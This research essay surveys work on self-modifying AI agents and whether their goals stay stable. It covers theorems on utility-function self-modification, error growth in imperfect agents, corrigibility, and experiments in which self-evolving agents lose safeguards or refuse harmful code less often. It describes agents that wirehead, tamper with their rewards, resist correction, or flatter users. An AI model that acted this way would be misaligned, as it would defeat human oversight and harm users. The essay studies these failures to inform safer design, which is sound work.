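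In one run, the program's intelligence rose from 11.5 to 79.3, then 173.4, then 246.0, and stayed there while the agent's computing power kept growing by 0.1% a step. niplav thinks such early jumps probably come from climbing to a local maximum, a point higher than everything around it. But agents didn't always stop permanently. In nine of the 14 runs, the agent made at least one sudden jump after the first step, and one of these jumps made it about 16 times as intelligent. An agent that has settled down may start changing again when it gets enough computing power to search further.

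The model is weak evidence about real systems, and niplav no longer endorses it much. Its hills come from a method for drawing artificial landscapes, and real programs probably vary far more in ability. The simulated agent also measures every program correctly and has no goals that could change. Still, an agent that stops at a local optimum misses improvements without changing its goals.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

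Changes the agent makes before it stops could still alter its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will try to prevent this. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent also pursue it, so an agent that can predict the effects of its actions has a reason to keep its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, which would make it work against everything it had wanted before.

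On this account, uncertainty should make a capable agent careful. A faster algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change to its goals harms it for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such an agent to study itself in detail and state its goals explicitly before it changes anything.

He also describes exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. It might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change, not because it is uncertain about which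 version of itself is best.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utility by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, one unit at the next step is worth 0.9 now. Each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function.

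Let *u*<sub>*t*</sub> be the agent's present utility function and *u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> the one it will have after the action. Let π be its present policy and π<sub>*t*+1</sub> the next one. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and *E* is the average over possible observations. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action:

- Hedonistic: *E*[*u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ*V*<sup>π</sup>]. The agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then.
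- Ignorant: *E*[*u*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*<sup>π</sup>]. It uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- Realistic: *E*[*u*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*<sup>π<sub>*t*+1</sub></sup>]. It uses its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score. To add numbers, suppose the agent plays one game per step, wins 60% of them and earns 1 for each win, with γ at 0.9. If it uses the bug, its successor will have no reason to play well and will win only 5% of its later games. The three value functions then give these totals:

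| Value function | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to switch to a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent is indifferent between its possible self-modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

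The proof of the third theorem goes one step at a time. Suppose some successor would act worse than the original policy after a possible observation. Selecting it would lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent that chooses optimally won't do so. The successor it selects therefore also acts optimally by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies to the next choice.

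The agent can still modify itself, for example to run faster. Its successors may also contain bad instructions for situations they will never reach. But the agent doesn't need a rule against self-modification, because it already rates harmful changes poorly by its present goals.

The theorem rules out replacing the utility function, but the chess player could still hack the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna on when agents have an incentive to tamper with the process that rewards them. One way to remove the incentive is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function. *The Veto Variable* also describes the 2016 result as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges the future by its current utility function. That description is too simple,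 because an ignorant agent also judges the future this way. For self-modification to be harmless, the agent must also foresee what its successor will do.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required step toward a goal she has at the time.

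A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent it. Another critic compared two agents that make paper clips. Each chooses between two actions that produce ten paper clips now, but one action also gives the agent the goal of making cakes. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either action, but one that cares about all the paper clips it will ever make avoids the new goal.

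The critics are right about an agent whose goal concerns what happens in the world, such as whether the wall ends up blue. Southan's position suits an agent that doesn't count an unmet goal as a failure once it has given that goal up. Such an agent loses nothing by abandoning a goal, so its goals could change without any error in its reasoning. Southan stressed in the discussion that the argument isn't a prediction that AIs will abandon their goals, and accepted that they might keep them for other reasons.

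The dispute therefore does not refute the 2016 theorems, but it shows how much they depend on the agent's design. Designers who write an agent's value function can make it realistic. It is harder to know how a trained model evaluates the future, and neither side of the dispute shows whether such models do so realistically.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. An agent that can't find the best change to itself doesn't meet this condition. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model to study what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. They measure how much utility the agent stands to lose from each step onward, compared with the most it could still achieve.

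They first consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly inaccurate knowledge. With γ at 0.9, an agent that earned 1 at every step would have a total value of 10. The possible losses are then:

- If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01, this is 0.2.
- If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With ε at 0.01, this is about 1.65.
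- If it discounts the future too heavily, the loss also has a fixed limit, which depends on its discount factor and the correct one.

These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An agent with a slightly wrong goal judges every possible successor by that goal, so its goal remains stable but slightly wrong.

A fixed limit can still be high. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can earn a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. The agent values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. Under the correct factor, the first is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

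The limits also depend on the error being small in every situation. A customer-service agent's ratings might track good service closely in ordinary cases but be completely wrong when a customer enjoys flattery. That agent has a large ε, so the formula gives only a very weak guarantee.

Imperfect choices are more dangerous. Suppose the agent's knowledge is correct, but its expected utility at the start may fall short of the best possible by up to ε. Tětek and colleagues prove that its expected loss from step *t* onward can be as large as

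min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the limit starts at 0.01. It reaches about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. At about step 67 it reaches its ceiling of 10, which means the agent may have lost everything it could still have achieved.

The error grows because of discounting. A loss of 10 at step 67 counts as only 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or about 0.0096, at step 1. Because this is less than 0.01, a first version that is almost perfect by its own standard can still cause a complete collapse 66 steps later.

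Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does this. It can take a good action, which earns 1, or a bad action, which earns 0. Each version selects the next one in a fixed series. With these numbers, the first 66 versions take the good action and every later version takes the bad one. No version has to be deceived or make a mistake that is large when measured from step 1.

The limit applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, so a serious loss can come much sooner in a rare case. Suppose a particular observation has a one-in-a-thousand chance at the first step, and the agent selects a successor that earns nothing after that observation. The successor could otherwise have earned 1 at every later step, so the loss in that case is 9, measured from step 1. The expected loss is 0.009, which is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01.

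When ε is 0, the result gives another proof that realistic agents make harmless changes. Tětek and colleagues say that, unlike the original theorem, this holds only with probability 1 and not in every case. The two statements are equivalent here, because both papers assume finitely many possible observations at each step, each with some chance of occurring. A failure in any particular case would therefore have a positive probability.

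### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Tětek and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent can lose exponentially more if it can modify itself than if it can't. But this conclusion depends on holding the two agents to different standards. An agent that can't modify itself could also take the good action for 66 steps and the bad one forever after, and still lose less than 0.01 measured from step 1. It is safer only if its choices stay within 0.01 of the best in every situation it meets, not just at the start.

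Many fixed agents may be about as good at their last decision as at their first, because they work out each decision in the same way. We can't assume this of a self-modifying agent, because a different program makes its later decisions. The danger is that later versions don't have to meet the standard that the first one did.

The result also describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that when errors in the agent's goals are random, the average loss can still be a quarter of the worst-case limit, so those limits aren't far from what might happen by chance. They have no similar result for imperfect choices, and their only example of exponential decline in that case is the agent they constructed. They suspect that more realistic models would behave similarly over long periods, but say this needs checking.

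Other assumptions make the model harsher than most real situations. The agent can make any modification at any step, its utility function neither rewards nor penalises self-modification, and nobody outside can correct it. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew how imperfect it was would be more reluctant to change itself. This knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

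### Which restraint suits which uncertainty

An agent that doesn't know the best change to itself is one of these imperfect choosers, but the collapse comes from the harmful changes it makes, not from the uncertainty itself. If the agent kept its first version whenever it was in doubt, and that version stayed within 0.01 of the best in every situation, it would never stand to lose more than 0.01 from any step onward. An agent can therefore have stable goals without knowing the best change, and a stopping rule is enough to deal with its uncertainty.

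Misjudging gains and risks is more serious because it can lead an agent to keep accepting harmful changes indefinitely. Wu and colleagues' shrinking error budget suits this problem, but it can't stop changes that raise a proxy score while worsening performance on the true objective.

An agent may also be unable to tell whether a change affects its goals. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing that assumption an important next step. Until someone does, the safest policy for such an agent is to reject any change whose effect on its goals it can't assess, or to demand proof for changes to the code that interprets its goals. Goertzel's requirement that each change in goals be smaller than the last could limit the drift from changes the agent accepts, provided it can measure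 that drift.

Designers could instead store the goals in code that the agent can't modify. Omohundro, like Goertzel in his later work, expects a capable agent to work around such barriers. A hedonistic chess player would have reason to do so, while a realistic one would want to keep the protection. Protected code therefore helps prevent accidents, but it doesn't correct a value function that rewards the agent for changing its goals.

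The most direct remedy for imperfect choices that grow worse over time is a gate that applies the first version's standard at every step. In the example with 66 good versions, the loss from the collapse is 0.0096 measured from step 1, but about 0.0106 from step 2. Such a gate with a tolerance of 0.01 would therefore stop the series at the second step.

That gate would have to account for all the changes a successor might later make, as Schmidhuber requires of the proof searcher. A simpler gate might compare only the next version with the present one, as if no further changes would follow. Each change could then cause a loss of up to 0.01, and a hundred changes could cause a loss of 1. The decline would be steady instead of exponential, and designers could limit the total loss by making the tolerance smaller each time. Limiting only the number of changes would be less reliable, because a single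 bad change can cause the whole loss.

Giving more weight to the future also slows the decline, because it leaves the agent less room for distant mistakes. With ε still at 0.01 but γ at 0.99, the worst-case loss reaches its ceiling at about step 918 instead of step 67. However, planning also becomes harder, because the highest possible total rises from 10 to 100, so coming within 0.01 of the best requires ten times the relative accuracy.

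People could also limit the loss by restoring the agent's first version every 20 steps. If that version was again within 0.01 of the best from wherever it restarted, and γ was 0.9, the worst-case loss from any step onward would stay below 0.08. Restoring the agent wouldn't undo damage it had already done to its surroundings. People could also use these interruptions to correct a goal or belief that had been slightly wrong from the beginning, which the agent's stability would otherwise preserve.

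Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent has a reason to resist this kind of correction, because a new goal would score badly by its present one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes removing that reason by having the agent choose its actions as if any update sent through a designated channel would leave its goal unchanged. The agent then sees nothing to gain from blocking the update. This resembles the ignorant agent's indifference, but it applies only to changes that arrive through the designated channel.

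Correction also requires an agent that can still learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on Wang and colleagues' work on learning and warns that changes that raise an agent's utility now may damage its ability to learn later. For example, an agent might improve its score by making its present behaviour harder to alter. It could then fail to learn from people's corrections, or apply them only to the exact cases it was shown. A gate should therefore test both how a successor scores and whether it still responds to correction.

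## Whether a stable successor is a friendly one

A successor can keep the original agent's goals perfectly and still be dangerous, because those goals may have been bad for people. It can also lose them and end up with better ones. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Friendly successors | Unfriendly successors |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable goals** | A dam's manager aims to protect everyone in the valley, and so do all its successors. | A dam's manager aims only to keep water from overflowing the wall. Its successors keep that aim and flood the villages downstream whenever the reservoir fills. |
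| **Unstable goals** | An agent built to earn high ratings has a successor that tries to solve customers' problems. | An agent built to solve customers' problems has a successor that tries to earn high ratings, and flatters people. |

The change from earning ratings to solving problems was lucky, and nothing prevents the next successor from changing again.

Suppose designers build 100 agents and give 80 of them friendly goals. If the goals are perfectly stable, 80 agents stay friendly and 20 stay unfriendly, however often they modify themselves. Now suppose the goals are less stable. Each year 1% of the friendly agents become unfriendly, but people find and correct half of the unfriendly ones. The number of unfriendly agents falls from 20 to about 11 in the first year and eventually settles at about two. Without correction, the same instability would in time make nearly all 100 agents unfriendly.

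Stability is very valuable when the starting goals are good or when nobody can correct them later. A little drift with reliable correction can be better still, if people recognise an unfriendly agent before it does irreversible harm. The value of stability also depends on how wrong the goals are. Tětek and colleagues proved that goals that are slightly wrong in every situation cause only a limited loss.

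### Why a stable agent resists correction

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early example of the resistance to correction that Everitt and colleagues later acknowledged in realistic agents. An agent with three goals has a reason to stop a programmer from deleting one of them, even if that goal was a typing error, because its successor would pursue only the other two.

The same reasoning also protects the agent's goals from harmful self-modification, so designers can't simply remove it.

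Giving the agent a higher goal of pleasing its programmer would not necessarily make it friendly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is instructed to love its parents and takes this as a reason to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. The programmer then adds a higher goal, that he be satisfied with the AI's goals. The AI plans to rewire his brain, since that would satisfy him most.

### Goals that may be mistaken

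An agent already treats its plans as correctable. If it plans to drive to a shop for juice and learns that the shop is closed, it drops the plan, because the plan was only a means of getting juice. Yudkowsky wanted an agent to treat its final goals in a similar way, as uncertain estimates of something outside itself. He called this "external reference semantics" and compared three ways an agent could represent the goal of being friendly:

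- It could aim at whatever its memory holds under the label "friendliness". It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- It could aim at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. Editing the description would gain it nothing, but it would resist programmers who tried to improve the description.
- It could aim at the real thing that the description approximates. Editing the description wouldn't change that thing, just as editing a map doesn't move a mountain, and the programmers' comments would be useful evidence about it.

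He recommended aiming at the real thing, and gave an example of how the agent would learn about it. The agent is 90% confident that some action is friendly. If the action is friendly, the agent expects its programmer to approve 80% of the time and to object by mistake only once in 10,000 cases. If the action is unfriendly, it expects an objection 90% of the time and mistaken approval 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an objection makes the probability that the action is unfriendly

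(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%

One objection from the programmers is enough to reverse the agent's opinion of an action. Approval would raise its confidence that the action is friendly to 99.86%. Silence would also raise it, to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

An agent that reasons this way has its own motive to let people correct it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the agent doesn't know which of two descriptions of friendliness is right. It will choose correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers and 50% of the time if it guesses. Silencing them would make it less likely to achieve its goal, whichever description is right.

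The proposal depends on the agent treating the programmers' words as evidence. Yudkowsky warned that if certain messages merely raise or lower the strength of a goal, the messages become the real goal, even if that strength is called a probability. The agent may then try to produce the messages itself. He also recognised a circularity, since a young AI learns from its programmers that they are reliable. If it has an independent reason to distrust them, their assurances can't remove the doubt, because untrustworthy programmers would give the same assurances.

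The motive also weakens as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that an action is friendly, and that a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good. Asking first would prevent a mistake only once in a thousand times, so the agent won't ask if the delay would reduce the action's value by even 1%. If its confidence is misplaced, it stops listening when it most needs correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* recommends making uncertainty about human goals a part of the design that the agent can't modify. That would preserve the motive, but designers would have to decide how much uncertainty to include, since an agent with too much would keep asking about things people had already settled.

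### Whether reflection improves goals

In 2001 Yudkowsky also hoped that a well-designed AI would use self-modification to correct mistakes in its goals and even in its underlying philosophy. Different teams of programmers would then end up with the same friendly AI, whatever errors each had made.

He based this hope partly on the role of facts in moral disagreements. He imagined a planet where two factions argue over which side of the road to drive on, although both want to prevent accidents. An AI that found out which side was safer could settle the dispute. He argued that human moral views depend on many beliefs and habits of reasoning that can be improved, and that improving all of them might lead to a great deal of agreement. He didn't expect this to happen automatically, because the AI would need some correct goals to start from.

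The example works because the factions share a goal. If one wanted more accidents, learning which side was safer would only help each faction pursue its own aim.

Yudkowsky is now much more pessimistic about AIs that learn their goals through training. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that an AI will use its present preferences to decide which preferences to have. They make this argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. The AI may understand exactly what goals its creators intended and not want to adopt them. Similarly, people have learned that evolution shaped them to spread their genes, but few devote their lives to donating sperm or eggs.

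An AI that makes overconfident predictions has a reason to improve them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Wanting to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall may also look like a defect to a person, but an AI with that goal has no such reason to change it. When it reflects, it finds that wanting the cheesecakes leads to more of them, which is what it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that reflection could remove any human values that training had instilled. An AI might start with an impulse of curiosity that makes it explore. Once it can calculate which investigations are worthwhile, it may delete the impulse as a crude substitute for the calculation. People keep their curiosity because they also value it for its own sake, and an AI might not.

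This argument is convincing for impulses that are only means to other goals. It is weaker for values the AI holds for their own sake, because the reasoning that protects the cheesecakes would protect kindness too. An AI that gave human welfare a small weight in its goals would have a reason to keep that weight, though its other goals might usually outweigh human welfare. But training may instead produce several conflicting impulses, with kindness only one of them. The AI would then have to decide how to reconcile them, and small differences in how it first thinks about the conflict could determine which impulse survives.

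The hope of 2001 and the later argument could both be right, because the hope was for an AI designed to treat its goals as estimates, and the argument is about AIs whose goals emerge from training. Human moral change gives the hope some support, since people who once ignored the suffering of slaves came to care about it. But those people already had some capacity for sympathy, and nobody knows how to make sure a trained model has an equivalent.

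### Losing the ability to learn from correction

An agent that doesn't resist correction may still lose the ability to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes three ways self-modification could cause this. The agent might discard a concept that its rewards never required, such as consent, and so be unable to represent a complaint about it. It might give less weight to human feedback while continuing to learn from task rewards. Or it might adopt a rule against any later change that would make it easier to correct.

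All three seem possible, but the paper's experiment is weak evidence for them. It trained classifiers on an artificial task, stopping some at a preset point and letting others continue for 2.4 times as much optimisation. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Each then received the same small correction, which raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for those that had stopped and 0.44 for those that had continued. The reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points, several times the 0.06-point difference between these gains. The classifiers also didn't choose any changes to themselves.

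The paper describes the study as a toy example. It also cites research in which neural networks lose some of their ability to learn during long training. These findings make the danger more plausible, but such a loss can happen without self-modification. The idea that an agent would make itself harder to correct because correction lowers its reward is still a hypothesis.

### Safety before and after self-modification

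There is better evidence that self-modification can make an agent's present behaviour less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow without an attacker steering the changes.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent with frozen weights worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies as memories. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the memories in its instructions, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The experiment compared an agent with memories to one without, so it can't show whether other text about coding would have had a similar effect.

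Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds, and its safety collapsed. Goertzel's limit on the speed of goal change would have to catch sudden shifts like this one.

Shao and colleagues also let a system optimise its workflow on programming tasks for 20 rounds. The final version wrote three answers and combined them into one. The combining step looked harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the details made harmful code more effective. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

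Changes to weights can have similar effects. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and learns from its own failures. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

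These experiments measure behaviour, not goals. A coding agent may refuse less often because it has become more inclined to finish any programming task, and that is dangerous even if its goals have not changed.

Before-and-after comparisons also need a control, because agents vary from run to run. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying personal assistant with a copy that couldn't modify itself. The assistants managed a fictional person's emails, finances, health records and other files. They first did ordinary tasks and revised their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, then took safety tests that they could complete without doing harm. In one case, an assistant had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

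In 720 tests with three language models, the self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks and the fixed ones 35.7%. The self-modifying assistants failed 316 of the safety tests, and the fixed ones failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed assistant would pass and the self-modifying one would fail, which partly explains why the fixed ones had no failures.

The results for all 3,435 candidate tests are more informative. The self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of them (32.2%), and the fixed ones failed 833 (24.3%). Only the self-modifying assistant failed in 514 tests, and only the fixed one failed in 242. Self-modification therefore made failures more common overall, though it sometimes prevented them. Even this difference is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the search kept revising tasks to expose failures.

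The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing studies don't establish how often agents become less safe when nobody is attacking them. A fair test would use ordinary proposed changes and a fixed set of safety checks. It would also record which changes the gate accepted and rejected, so researchers could tell whether the selection of changes caused any decline in safety.

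### Goals inherited through context

Successors may also pick up bad goals from records that earlier agents leave behind. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agents were told to maximise profit but kept receiving messages that urged them to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift by how much money an agent held in stocks that served the wrong goal.

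The older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models stayed almost entirely on target. The researchers then gave the newer models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, now drifted. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where agents put emergency room patients in order, most models recovered.

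This is only indirect evidence about self-modification, because the agents' code and weights never changed. Some of the measured drift may also not have been a change of goal. In a related test, several models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. Still, a self-modifying agent often keeps logs and notes for its successors, so checking only its code could miss a source of drift. Menon and colleagues add that a model more resistant to drift would be harder to correct if it had a hidden harmful goal.

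### Cautious and bold self-modification compared on harm

Most comparisons of cautious and bold gates measure task scores, but the one in *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measures harm. The agent in the study kept login details for several people, and its instructions contained four overlapping safeguards against using the wrong person's account. In most of the 411 runs, the change proposed in each round was to delete one safeguard, and a gate compared the old and new versions on a batch of tasks, usually 40.

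The bold gate accepted any version that solved more tasks. After eight rounds, it left the agent unprotected in five of six runs, and its final agents misused an account in 32% of tests on average. The cautious gate required a statistically significant improvement. It left the agent unprotected in none of its six runs, and its final agents caused no harm in the tests.

Because the safeguards overlapped, deleting one caused almost no visible harm while another still worked, so the bold gate often accepted a deletion because the new version scored higher by chance. The cautious gate rejected most of these deletions, but it also accepted only 8% of real improvements of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 96% for the bold gate.

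The cautious gate often failed to preserve safeguards that actually lowered the score. In a second simulation, the agent had to clear out old data without deleting anything still in use. With only three steps allowed per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. With the same language model as before, the cautious gate now lost protection in seven of 12 runs, and the bold gate in 11. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 points, all six agents stayed protected if their cautious gates used 20 test tasks, but all six lost protection if the gates used 40. More testing could make the outcome worse because it made it easier to establish that deleting the safeguard raised the score.

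Testing directly for harm helped, but it didn't show how many backup safeguards remained. One agent that had passed such tests misused accounts in 2.5% of runs with its original language model, but in 57.5% with a weaker model and the same instructions. A stricter gate accepted a change only if the agent stayed safe after losing any one of its safeguards. This prevented the loss of protection in both simulations, though it lowered task success by 35 points in the second. Making just the most important safeguard unchangeable also protected all six agents in the second simulation, and lowered task success by only 5 points.

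These results favour caution about safety itself over caution about scores. However, the experiments show how gates respond to proposed deletions, not how often agents propose them, because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions. When a language model wrote its own changes, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened the checks inside one.

*DoppelVet* (2026) describes another safety check, which compares a proposed change with an alternative that the agent's usual gate does not distinguish from it, and observes how both behave before either becomes permanent. With this check, the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point during ten rounds of self-modification fell from 30.39% to 0.43%.

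A system that keeps its old versions can undo a bad change only if it also chooses the right one. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), selection by past scores kept the same unsafe programs in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative.
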